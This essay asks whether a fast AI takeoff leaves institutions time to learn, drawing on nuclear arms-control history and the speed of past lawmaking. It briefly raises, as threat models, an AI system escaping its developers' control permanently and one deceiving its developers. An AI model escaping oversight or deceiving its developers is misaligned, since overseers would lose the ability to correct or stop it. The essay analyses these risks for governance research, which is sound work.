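# Whether a fast AI takeoff leaves time for institutions to learn

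## What would it mean for institutions to have time to learn?

A *takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Nobody knows when a takeoff might begin, and researchers disagree about whether it would last decades, years or months. Its length matters to governments because they have mostly learned from experience how to control dangerous technologies. Something goes wrong, people find out why, legislators or diplomats change the rules, and inspectors discover whether the new rules work.

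People who hope the same process will be good enough for AI usually point to nuclear weapons. The first agreed limits on them came 18 years after Hiroshima, and after several crises that could have ended in war. Even so, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison wrote in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that there had been 78 years without a second nuclear war and that only nine states had the bomb. They say this is partly because Washington and Moscow, though bitter rivals, discovered that they shared some interests. Neither wanted the weapons to spread or wanted to be the first victim of a war. If people could handle nuclear weapons so badly at first, survive, and then build controls, perhaps they can do the same with AI.

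Rohit Krishnan's *The AI vibe shift* gives an engineer's version of this hope. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann warned that the globe was "dangerously small" for the explosive power people would have by 1980. The catastrophe did not come. Krishnan finds no easy explanation, but suggests that the conditions that bring out the worst in people weaken as everyone gets richer. For AI, he trusts engineering. In his view, people make a technology safe as they build it, because nobody would use it otherwise, and they advance by solving the problems seen in the previous step.

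Both versions assume that a crisis will arrive before the technology can do irreversible harm, and that enough time will remain afterwards for people to act on it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post whose authors favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development, lists eight criteria for a useful warning. One is that the event must be "timely", meaning that it comes while prevention is still possible. Another post, *Warning shots* (2026), argues that a timely warning is not guaranteed with AI, since a single incident could kill everyone. Kissinger and Allison are far more hopeful about the nuclear precedent, but they too note that arms control developed over decades and that AI moves too fast for lengthy negotiations. Krishnan says that people adjust to technology at human speeds. That is reassuring only if the technology also changes the world at human speeds, which he expects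 because money, materials and organisational inertia slow it down.

The nuclear comparison therefore depends on how much time institutions have and how long they need to respond. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that the same differences recur. AI progresses faster, which shortens the time available. Institutions may also need longer to respond, because software is harder to monitor than uranium and there is no shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is itself a useful lesson.

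### The window and the learning cycle

The *first dangerous capability* is the earliest AI ability that can cause serious harm from which society can still recover. The ability to break into a city's water utility would qualify. A *decisive capability* is an AI ability so great that existing institutions could not reverse its misuse or a loss of control over it. It might let an AI system escape its developers permanently, or give one state a military lead before others can adapt. According to Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Sam Winter-Levy on AI and nuclear deterrence, a very fast takeoff could open periods of military vulnerability, although this idea faces constraints that people underrate.

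The *window* is the time between the first dangerous capability and a decisive one. During the window, institutions learn from *survivable crises*, which are serious enough to change policy but limited enough that people can still change it afterwards. A crisis can fail either condition. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* describes a pandemic so severe that governments have no attention left for AI, while companies keep developing it much as before.

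A *learning cycle* is the time from a harmful event to a binding response that works. It has four stages: recognition, diagnosis, decision and enforcement.

In the recognition stage, officials with the power to act learn that a harm has occurred and accept that AI had a material part in it. They need incident reports, monitoring, and some way to trace causes. Occasionally one event is enough. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* recounts how an early internet worm stunned the Pentagon's research agency and led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team. A pandemic started with AI's help would be much harder to recognise as such. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* points out that scientists have still not settled where COVID-19 or the 1918 influenza came from, that a designed pathogen might carry no trace of AI, and that the company whose model gave the help might not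 have kept the conversation. Even when people agree on the facts, they can disagree about whether an event is a warning or a small bug that an engineer can patch. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* relays the writer Gwern's remark, about the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

Diagnosis means finding out what failed and what would have prevented it. Investigators need logs, access to the model, and enough skill to reproduce the failure. If they misdiagnose it, the response may fix the wrong thing and waste the whole round of learning. Suppose police in a wealthy democracy turned armed robots on a crowd. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* warns that the blame might fall on the police department and the manufacturer rather than on the AI development that made the robots possible.

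A legislature, a regulator or a group of states then has to make a binding decision, which requires legal authority, a workable proposal and political support. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that incidents help most at this stage, because governments are reactive by design and find it easier to respond to a demonstrated failure than to a forecast. But harm does not automatically produce political support. COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and governments have since bought surprisingly little protection against the next pandemic. An incident can even strengthen the case for more AI. The AI company Anthropic disrupted a 2025 cyber operation in which an AI agent did most of the work, then argued that the abilities the attackers had used also made its model crucial for defence. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It,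 Everyone Dies*, concludes that an AI disaster would probably lead to a halt only if people had already begun to worry about superintelligence.

Enforcement is the stage in which a rule begins to change what companies and governments do. It needs inspectors, penalties, and a way to see who complies. Kissinger and Allison observe that nuclear constraints emerged where each side could verify what the other was doing. AI deployment is hard to observe, unlike warheads and reactors, which are physical objects that people can count. Enforcement also includes waiting for results, because nobody knows whether a response works until it has been in force for a while.

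### Counting the rounds

If *W* is the length of the window and *L* is the length of one learning cycle, institutions have time for *W/L* successive cycles, rounded down to a whole number.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the window is six years and each cycle of learning takes two. Institutions then get three rounds. They can adopt a poor rule after one crisis, replace it after the next, and still have a round left to correct the replacement. If the window is nine months instead, they get only 0.375 of a round. Say the two-year cycle consists of two months for recognition, four for diagnosis, twelve for decision and six for enforcement. When the nine months run out, institutions have finished the diagnosis but are only three months into the decision, and enforcement hasn't begun.

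This arithmetic is optimistic because it assumes a crisis strikes on the first day of the window. If the first survivable crisis comes after a delay *D*, the number of rounds is (*W* − *D*)/*L*. In the six-year window, a first crisis at the end of the third year leaves time for only one complete round. In the nine-month window, a first crisis at the end of the third month leaves six months for everything from recognition to enforcement.

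Capability also keeps rising while people deliberate. If some measure of it doubles every year, the newest systems at the end of a two-year cycle are four times as capable as the ones that caused the crisis. If it doubles every three months, they are 256 times as capable, and a rule that fitted the original incident may no longer fit any system in use. Separate agencies can learn about more dangers at once by running cycles in parallel, for example on cyberattacks and biological weapons. But parallel cycles don't help with a bad rule, because nobody can correct it until its faults have shown.

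Whether institutions have time to learn depends on how long the takeoff lasts relative to how long they need to learn. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), imagine the twentieth century's nuclear history at ten times its actual pace. In that version, Hiroshima comes three months after the start of the Manhattan Project. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

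Yet if every process ran ten times faster, human thought included, the window and the cycle would shrink together and the number of rounds would stay the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, but they worry that technology would speed up while people and official schedules would not, as if technical change kept its normal pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In one of their examples, the US drug regulator had to give at least 15 days' public notice of an advisory meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine, and the meeting took place almost a month after the trial results. They allow that AI advisers might help officials decide faster, which would shorten *L*, but they still expect human brains and institutional calendars to limit the pace. They conclude that trial and error on the timescale of human lifetimes would be too slow.

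### Where the clock starts

The six-year window and the nine-month window could belong to the same future. Suppose that AI systems take over all the work of AI researchers five years and three months after the first serious AI-enabled cyberattack, and that a decisive capability follows nine months later. Institutions then have six years, enough for three rounds of learning, if we count from the cyberattack, but only nine months, too short for one round, if we count from the full automation of AI research. People who agree on every date could therefore still disagree about whether institutions have time to learn.

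The window opens, by definition, with the first dangerous capability, which favours the earlier start. It may already be open. Anthropic disrupted the operation described above in 2025, and *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* also cites a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, in which intruders used AI coding agents to exploit vulnerabilities. The exact date will probably remain open to dispute, because no narrow capability separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes. For example, a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins.

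The reason to start measuring takeoff later is that progress might accelerate sharply once AI systems do the work of improving AI. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes his "crossover" point, after which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own work. Bostrom measures takeoff from a little earlier, at human-level AI. Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, measures it from when AI can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to when it can do 100%. Two forecasts of a "three-year takeoff" can therefore describe quite different amounts of warning.

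The value of the early years depends on whether their lessons apply to later AI systems. *Slow takeoff effect on outcomes* argues that people can study weaker AI systems before any system threatens human survival, but that this helps only if the dangers of the weaker systems resemble those of the stronger ones. Governments might learn from cyberattacks how to inspect AI companies and share information quickly, which would be useful later. They might learn little about an AI system that deceives its own developers. The years before automated AI research should therefore count as time to learn, but for less than their full length.

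Governments could also start learning before any harm occurs. *Warning shots* holds that states understood before the first detonation what nuclear weapons could do, and that politicians who understood the danger AI posed to them would not wait for a disaster either. Early understanding would let governments skip the recognition stage, but it did not complete the cycle in the nuclear case, where the United States proposed international control in 1946 and the Soviet Union refused.

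### Continuous, slow and visible progress

A *continuous takeoff* is one without jumps, in which each system is only somewhat more capable than the last. It can still be fast, though people arguing about takeoff often treat it as slow and assume that outsiders would see it coming. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual from one millimetre to the next but which nobody would want to ski down. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of image generators, which improved from crude black-and-white faces in 2014 to nearly photographic ones by late 2018 through a series of minor advances. A continuous takeoff can be faster still. Davidson's forecast assumed no jumps, yet he put about 15% on a takeoff of less than one year and about 60% on less than five.

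People used to call a continuous takeoff "slow," which made the confusion worse. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time on average than a sudden one, because AI contributes to AI research from an earlier stage. He worries that policymakers will hear "slow" and assume they have years.

Continuity and slowness help institutions learn in different ways. Continuity makes survivable crises more likely because moderately dangerous systems exist before the most dangerous ones. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* therefore argues that dealing with problems as they come up is much more workable without sudden jumps in capability. The same post holds that the calendar time from human-level AI to superintelligence matters less than whether one project leaps ahead. That may be true for designing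 safe AI systems, but it cannot be true for legislation, because parliaments take months to pass laws however smoothly AI progresses.

AI progress is more visible to some people than to others. Suppose that a company trains a slightly better system every month, uses each one internally, and releases one a year. Its own researchers see twelve small steps. A regulator who knows only the released products sees one large step, up to a year late, and cannot start to recognise a danger that arose in between until the release. Military secrecy has a similar effect, since people without clearance cannot know how much armed forces already use AI.

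## How long did it take to agree limits on nuclear weapons?

The United States exploded the first nuclear device in the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki three weeks later. Eighteen years passed before the nuclear powers signed a treaty limiting their testing. The United States and the Soviet Union took almost 27 years to agree to limit the number of their long-range missile launchers.

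| Event | Date | Time since Trinity |
|---|---|---|
| US proposal for international control (Baruch Plan) | June 1946 | 11 months |
| First Soviet nuclear test | August 1949 | 4 years, 1 month |
| First US hydrogen bomb test | November 1952 | 7 years, 3 months |
| Founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency | July 1957 | 12 years |
| Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | 17 years, 3 months |
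| Hotline between Washington and Moscow | June 1963 | 17 years, 11 months |
| Partial test ban treaty | August 1963 | 18 years |
| Non-proliferation treaty | July 1968 | 22 years, 11 months |
| First limits on strategic arms (SALT I) | May 1972 | 26 years, 10 months |

According to the political scientist Joseph Nye's *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (2011), the Soviet Union rejected the earliest attempt, the Baruch Plan, as a ploy to preserve the American monopoly. Further disarmament efforts at the United Nations also failed. *The evolution of disarmament and arms control thought, 1945-1963* traces how American strategists came to doubt that disarmament was feasible, or even desirable. They turned to arms control, in which rivals keep their weapons but agree on measures that make war less likely. They had largely worked out its ideas by 1961, so developing the thinking behind the later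 treaties alone took 16 years.

The test ban was a modest start, since it prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left the signatories free to test underground. Cameron (2020) reports in *What History Can Teach* that the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate the treaty could even increase American superiority, because the United States was better at underground testing. The arsenals kept growing until 1986, when the superpowers had more than 70,000 weapons between them, according to Miller's *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?*. The world total has since fallen to almost 12,000, as Moniz (2025) notes in *Eighty years at the nuclear brink*.

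A learning cycle ends only when the response works, so its length depends on the response's aim. The cycle took 18 years if the aim was to stop the superpowers testing nuclear weapons in the open air, and 41 years if it was to stop their arsenals growing.

### What Washington and Moscow learned

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), Nye gave the best-known explanation of how the two governments came to agree limits on nuclear weapons. In his account, a government learns when new knowledge changes its idea of its own interests, and then its policies. He looked at five areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of deterrent forces.

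Each side learned early, from its own weapons tests and modelling, how destructive nuclear weapons were. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev recalled that after he heard the facts he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons". American leaders reached similar conclusions, but the two governments did not jointly declare until 1985 that a nuclear war cannot be won.

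Both governments learned from false alarms and accidents how easily they could lose control of a confrontation. They set up the hotline in 1963 and agreed to further measures on accidents and naval incidents in the early 1970s.

The first US policy on the spread of nuclear weapons backfired. The Atoms for Peace programme exported civilian nuclear technology. Nye explained in an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1987) that officials hoped recipients would use it only for peaceful purposes and that the exports would give Washington some leverage over them. Instead, the programme created a powerful lobby for nuclear energy and helped provide India with the materials for its 1974 nuclear explosion. Both superpowers gradually stopped believing that exports would stay peaceful, and in the mid-1960s they began working together on what became the non-proliferation treaty.

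The United States and the Soviet Union came to see the arms race as expensive and volatile, but took more than two decades to turn this shared belief into formal limits.

Planning a deterrent force means choosing weapons that let a country retaliate reliably without tempting either side to strike first. By late 1945, the strategist Bernard Brodie had drafted the main idea, that a country must be able to hit back after an attack. Both superpowers built forces that could do this, but Miller notes that the superpowers also aimed at each other's weapons, so every addition to one arsenal gave the other side more targets to cover. The 1972 agreements froze the number of missile launchers and banned nationwide missile defences, but did little about accuracy or the number of warheads on each missile. Cameron relates that by 1985 the strategist Thomas Schelling was complaining that arms control had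 "gone off the tracks".

Learning was also uneven within governments. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American nuclear bombers, told a civilian investigator that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. When the investigator objected that this was not national policy, LeMay replied that it was his own policy. In 1960 his old command drew up a war plan to strike the Soviet Union and China, which it treated as a single bloc, with a total of 2,164 megatons.

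Cameron's explanation of the treaties relies less on learning. He argues that the superpowers used them to protect their joint dominance, above all against a nuclear-armed West Germany and the spread of the bomb to newly independent states. The two explanations are compatible, since governments may have to learn that they share an interest. But if Cameron is right, the treaties also depended on there being two dominant powers that both wanted to keep things as they were.

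### Who does the learning?

Later researchers have disputed whether states can learn or only the people in them can. Khan and Jacobs (2014), in *The Challenges of Nuclear Learning in South Asia*, found no consensus. They suggest that one person's lesson becomes an institution's when the institution writes it into its standard procedures, and that, viewed broadly enough, states learn too. They also cite the analyst Peter Lavoy, who argues that governments can learn but rarely do. He thinks they need leaders who challenge basic assumptions and organisations that reward people for doing so.

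*Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf, 2018) separates factual learning about what nuclear weapons do from inferential learning about which policies follow from those facts. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about whether to abolish the weapons, stabilise deterrence or seek superiority. Knopf therefore rejects the idea that nuclear weapons automatically make leaders cautious. Leaders have to learn caution, and rival leaders have to draw similar conclusions.

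If lessons stay mainly with individuals, a country can lose them when its leaders change. Knopf thinks Vladimir Putin, Kim Jong Un and Donald Trump have begun to erode the arrangements that earlier leaders built. Zakaria's *The quiet collapse of global nuclear stability* describes a similar decline.

India and Pakistan show how hard it is to learn from other countries' experience. When they tested nuclear weapons in 1998, they could draw on half a century of Cold War history, but they still fought a limited war at Kargil the following year and massed their armies against each other in 2001 and 2002. Khan and Jacobs found that the two sides drew different and exaggerated lessons from the standoff. Indian officials concluded that mobilising their army had changed Pakistan's behaviour, while Pakistani officials concluded that their own mobilisation and nuclear weapons had deterred India. Some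 researchers believe that the crises followed one another too quickly for either government to work out what each one meant and learn from it.

### What did the Cuban crisis add?

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. They signed the test ban less than ten months later, but negotiations had begun several years before the crisis.

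Protests against radioactive fallout had made a test ban a higher priority in the 1950s, although President Eisenhower preferred other proposals. Talks began in 1958, and the three nuclear powers of the time stopped testing while they negotiated. Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, a history by a member of the agency's staff, says that they came close to an agreement in 1960. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended Eisenhower's chances of reaching one. In 1961 Khrushchev resumed testing, and his tests included the largest nuclear explosion ever. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency that September.

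The main obstacle was verification. Seismographs could not reliably distinguish underground explosions from earthquakes, and might miss a small bomb set off inside a large cavern. The Western governments wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Moscow resisted. Goodby and his colleagues therefore drafted a simpler treaty that did not cover underground tests. The United States and Britain presented it alongside a draft of a complete ban on 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the Cuban crisis. The Soviet Union immediately rejected both.

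Khrushchev was more willing to compromise after the crisis, and in December he offered to accept two or three inspections a year as part of a complete ban. President Kennedy believed that the Senate would never approve so few, because American negotiators had recently asked for 20, and talks collapsed in January. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, urged Kennedy to try again, and in April they proposed sending special envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev agreed in May, and on 2 July he announced that he could accept a ban that didn't cover underground tests. The envoys began work on 15 July and finished ten days later, using the text from the previous August.

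The crisis seems mainly to have changed Khrushchev's mind. Cameron argues that failure in Cuba persuaded him that confrontation was no longer useful, and that this allowed Kennedy to address the dangerous question of West German nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was also splitting from China, and Soviet scientists were pressing for a ban. Goodby accepts that most people see Cuba as the main reason for Khrushchev's renewed interest, but he thinks that without the agency the key decisions would probably have waited for Kennedy's second term, which never came because Kennedy was assassinated that November.

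Goodby drafted some of the letters and may overstate his own influence. Still, the envoys could not have finished in ten days if they had started from scratch. In terms of the learning cycle, the crisis sped up the decision, but most of the diagnosis was already done. Agreement took about nine months counting from the Cuban missile crisis, or nearly five years counting from the start of talks. Only governments that already have a draft, a negotiating partner and expert staff can hope for the shorter time.

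### The destructive power came first

The superpowers could destroy each other's societies well before they agreed any limits on nuclear weapons, a fact that people who find the nuclear precedent reassuring often overlook. Hydrogen bombs removed the practical ceiling on destructive power in the early 1950s. They also allowed engineers to make warheads small enough for intercontinental missiles, which cut the time for a response to less than an hour.

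Nuclear weapons probably became a decisive capability between the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952 and the American war plan of 1960, though the date is debatable. That was 7 to 15 years after Hiroshima, while the first treaty took 18 years. If reaching that treaty counts as one learning cycle, governments had time for only about 0.4 to 0.8 of a cycle before the weapons became decisive. They did most of their learning afterwards, when a single failure could have been final.

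Miller calls the years from 1945 to 1970 a period of "unmanaged competition", with almost no serious dialogue between the superpowers for much of it. Deterrence, restraint and luck might explain why the superpowers survived.

The best evidence for deterrence comes from the Cuban missile crisis. Researchers at Harvard interviewed participants on its 25th anniversary. Nye reports in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023) that even the slightest prospect of nuclear war had deterred Kennedy, although the United States had far more weapons. The political scientist John Mueller doubts that deterrence deserves so much credit. In *Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* he points out that the bomb prevented a third world war only if one would have happened without it, and that the memory of the Second World War also discouraged leaders from fighting.

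Leaders also held back when they had other choices. Kennedy settled the Cuban crisis partly by quietly removing American missiles from Turkey. The superpowers avoided fighting each other directly and largely respected each other's spheres of influence in Europe, though no treaty required it. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this caution, because the United States had no nuclear-armed opponent before 1949 and still did not use the bomb again. The historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Nye quotes, suggests that American officials may have been cautious more because of moral and public-relations concerns than because they feared escalation.

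Goodby says that luck "played a big part" in avoiding catastrophe over Cuba, but its role is hard to measure. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two, though Nye cautions that he did not necessarily mean an unlimited nuclear war. Even at those odds, the world would get through two such crises without war 25% to 44% of the time, so a peaceful outcome is weak evidence that the system was safe. No one knows what would have happened if LeMay had mistaken a Soviet exercise for an attack.

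The diplomats were also lucky. During the Moscow talks, Kennedy offered France technical help with its nuclear programme if it would stop testing in the atmosphere. President de Gaulle refused. Goodby believes that if France had accepted and the Soviets had found out, the Soviets would very likely have concluded that France was testing on America's behalf.

Learning can still greatly reduce the total risk. Nye (2022) reports a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% in the first year and fell by a fifth every year, the risk for all time would be only 5%. If the annual risk instead stayed at 1% for 18 years before it began to fall, the total would be about 20%, and most of that risk would come in the first 18 years. Nye argues that the Cuban crisis lowered the later risk because it frightened the leaders who went through it,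 but they had to survive the crisis to learn from it.

### Learning after a decisive AI capability

Institutions might also be able to keep learning after AI reached a decisive capability. They had that chance with nuclear weapons partly because a warhead in storage does nothing until somebody uses it, and some AI capabilities might be similar. For example, a government might have an AI system that could design a catastrophic pathogen, but keep it under guard and never use it for that purpose. Officials could then improve the safeguards for years, as they did with nuclear arsenals, provided that nobody stole or copied the system.

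Deterrence might help between states, as long as each could still retaliate and knew whom to blame. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but Nye notes that hostile software can go unnoticed for long periods and remain difficult to trace even after someone uses it. Many more decision-makers would also have to show restraint. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments built two, and governments have no monopoly on the chips, talent or knowledge needed for advanced AI.

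The nuclear precedent helps least with loss of control. If an AI system permanently escaped its developers, it could keep operating even if every government wanted it to stop, and threatening the developers with retaliation would not bring it back. Institutions would have to learn how to prevent such an escape before any system was capable of it. They might still have time to learn about a capability that people can possess without using, but that would be the same kind of gamble the superpowers took in the 1950s.

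## How quickly are laws and treaties made, in ordinary times and after a shock?

Governments have often acted faster than they did on nuclear weapons, especially when they did not need a rival's consent. In the seven cases below, they took between six weeks and eight and a half years to adopt a law or treaty. The last column shows when officials could first check for breaches or punish them or, for the Montreal Protocol, when the first limit applied. Times in brackets are measured from the starting point. No disaster prompted the AI Act, so its time is measured from the formal proposal and excludes earlier preparation.

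| Measure | Starting point | Adoption | Entry into force | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | June 2024 (3 years, 2 months) | August 2024 | Powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 (5 years, 3 months) |
| Patriot Act (US) | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | October 2001 (6 weeks) | October 2001 | Surveillance powers at once; identity checks by banks, October 2003 (2 years) |
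| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | July 2002 (8 months) | July 2002 | First inspections of large audit firms, 2003 (under 2 years) |
| Dodd-Frank Act (US) | Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | July 2010 (1 year, 10 months) | July 2010 onwards | First penalty by the new consumer bureau, July 2012 (3 years, 10 months) |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 (5 months) | October 1986 | No inspectors or penalties |
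| Montreal Protocol on ozone | Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | September 1987 (2 years, 4 months) | January 1989 | First limit, July 1989 (4 years, 2 months) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | UN finding of chemical attacks on Iran, March 1984 | September 1992 (8 years, 5 months) | April 1997 | First inspections, June 1997 (13 years, 3 months) |

### Lawmaking without a crisis

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, which did not suit a general-purpose model that people could use for almost anything. Legislators had to add rules for such models midway through the legislative process (*Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, 2024).

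The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties came later. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, companies that provide general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and enforcement began only in August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents from these companies, evaluate their models and fine them.

Companies have had longer to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) still gave August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. An amending law then delayed them until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *The EU AI Act timeline* dates that amendment to 27 July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline.

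Amending the Act took about eight months from the Commission's proposal in November 2025, although the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* had predicted that it would be difficult to amend. The amendment postponed duties, which was evidently easier than agreeing on them, but it also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes.

The EU's AI Act took 38 months from proposal to signature, nearly twice as long as the average EU law. The European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure* reports an average of 20 months across 415 laws completed between 2019 and 2024. The Act's complexity and novelty may explain the difference, since earlier research cited in *Time is of the essence* found that complex and new laws take significantly longer. A directive on the number of women on company boards took longer still,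 spending ten years stuck in the Council, where the member states vote.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of AI-related measures that took between 435 and 664 days from proposal to enactment. The slowest, which was hardly controversial, made AI a possible research topic for a fellowship at the National Weather Service. Most bills in Congress never become law, and when one does, agencies often still have to write the detailed rules.

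Estimates of how long the rules take vary widely. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 16 rules and found an average of about four years, ranging from one year to nearly 14. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* objects that a few extreme cases have given rulemaking a reputation for slowness. It found a median of 401 days from first notice to final rule. The two figures are compatible, because agencies can spend years on a rule before they publish the first notice. Adding either figure to the 435 to 664 days for a law gives a total of 2.3 to 5.8 years. The AI Act, at five years and three months, is towards the upper end of that range.

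### Lawmaking after a shock

Governments can decide much faster after a shock. President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, Congress approved a $700 billion rescue of the financial system within 18 days. It then took 22 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which changed how the government regulates banks.

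The EU can also move quickly. Its parliament has an urgent procedure, which it used for nearly 15% of the laws completed between 2019 and 2024, mostly in response to Brexit, COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. Those laws took 1.7 months on average. A 2023 law to speed up ammunition production took less than three months, including two rounds of negotiation with the Council. According to the European Parliament, its members accepted the procedure because nobody doubted the urgency and the proposals were narrow and often temporary. Members might agree that an AI incident was urgent, but a permanent system for licensing or inspecting AI developers would not be a narrow or temporary measure.

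A law passed quickly can still take years to implement. The Patriot Act required banks to verify their customers' identities, but regulators took until 2003 to finish the rules and put them into effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed accounting frauds at large American companies, created a board to oversee auditors, but the board had to hire staff and write standards before it could inspect anyone. Dodd-Frank left agencies to write hundreds of rules. One of them, the Volcker Rule, restricts banks from speculating with their own money. Regulators completed it in December 2013, and banks had until July 2015 to comply, almost seven years after Lehman failed.

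Mistakes in a hurried law can also last a long time. The government used the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk until Congress ended the practice in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden disclosed it. Congress passed the act in six weeks but took more than 13 years to correct this part of it. A complete learning cycle of two years would therefore be quick for a national law.

### What made the fast cases fast

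When legislators act within weeks, they are usually passing measures that have already been drafted. The Justice Department had asked for several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers in the 1990s, and Congress had refused. Senator Paul Sarbanes's bill on auditing had cleared its committee a week before the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a major accounting fraud in June 2002. The Senate then passed the bill 97 to 0, and Bush signed the final act five weeks after WorldCom's announcement. Legislators had begun studying the problem and drafting a response after Enron's collapse, and the WorldCom scandal sped up their decision, much as the Cuban missile crisis did for the partial test ban.

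Treaties can also be agreed quickly. States signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, only two months after the San Francisco conference opened, as van der Merwe and Hadshar note in their history of the Charter. The delegates worked from proposals that the great powers had drafted at Dumbarton Oaks the year before.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) compare the responses to the 2008 financial crisis, a 2017 ransomware attack and COVID-19. They argue that an effective response depends on how people frame the crisis, whether someone has legitimate authority to act, whether institutions and procedures already exist, and whether the main players' incentives are aligned. They think crises speed up existing procedures but rarely create new ones, and that chances to act pass as attention moves on and opponents regroup.

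Conditions were nearly ideal for agreeing a treaty quickly after Chernobyl. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave governments a place to negotiate, and in 1985 it had published guidelines on reporting accidents. Experts turned these into a convention in about four weeks during the summer of 1986. The convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force. Its obligations were also light, since governments had to tell each other about accidents that might spread radiation across borders but did not have to make their reactors any safer.

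Governments adopted a separate convention on safety duties in 1994, and it entered into force in 1996. Even this convention relies on countries reviewing each other's reports rather than on compulsory inspections. The learning cycle after Chernobyl therefore took six months for sharing warnings and more than ten years for binding governments to safety standards.

The Chemical Weapons Convention required much more of its members, who had to destroy their stockpiles and open chemical plants to international inspectors. It took effect four years after signature, once 65 countries had ratified it. The wait gave a preparatory commission time to recruit and train inspectors, who began work within weeks of the convention's entry into force.

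The Montreal Protocol fell in between. States had already agreed a general convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, and relatively few companies made the chemicals that damaged it. The protocol at first required its members only to halve their use of the main ones. This weak target did less harm because members could tighten it without ratifying a new treaty, and in 1990 they agreed to end the use of those chemicals altogether.

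### Would an AI treaty be fast?

Broader evidence on treaties suggests that an agreement with real duties would be slow. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* covers 21 agreements that mainly concern subjects other than intellectual property. After their texts were agreed, they took a median of 1.9 years and a mean of 3.4 years to enter into force, not counting the negotiations. Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part and when they came from different regions.

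An AI treaty could start with few parties, because only a few countries host the leading developers. But these include the United States and China. In *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making*, Kravik (2021) blames the current standstill in treaty-making mainly on the great powers' inability to agree on new binding rules.

Summit declarations may make international agreement look faster than it is. According to Uppsala University (2026), governments sign treaties partly to show support for an international norm, which is easy, but ratify them only when interest groups at home accept the agreement. The longer ratification takes, the more likely a change of government becomes. Uppsala University sees the same gap between declared support and binding commitment emerging in AI governance after the summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024.

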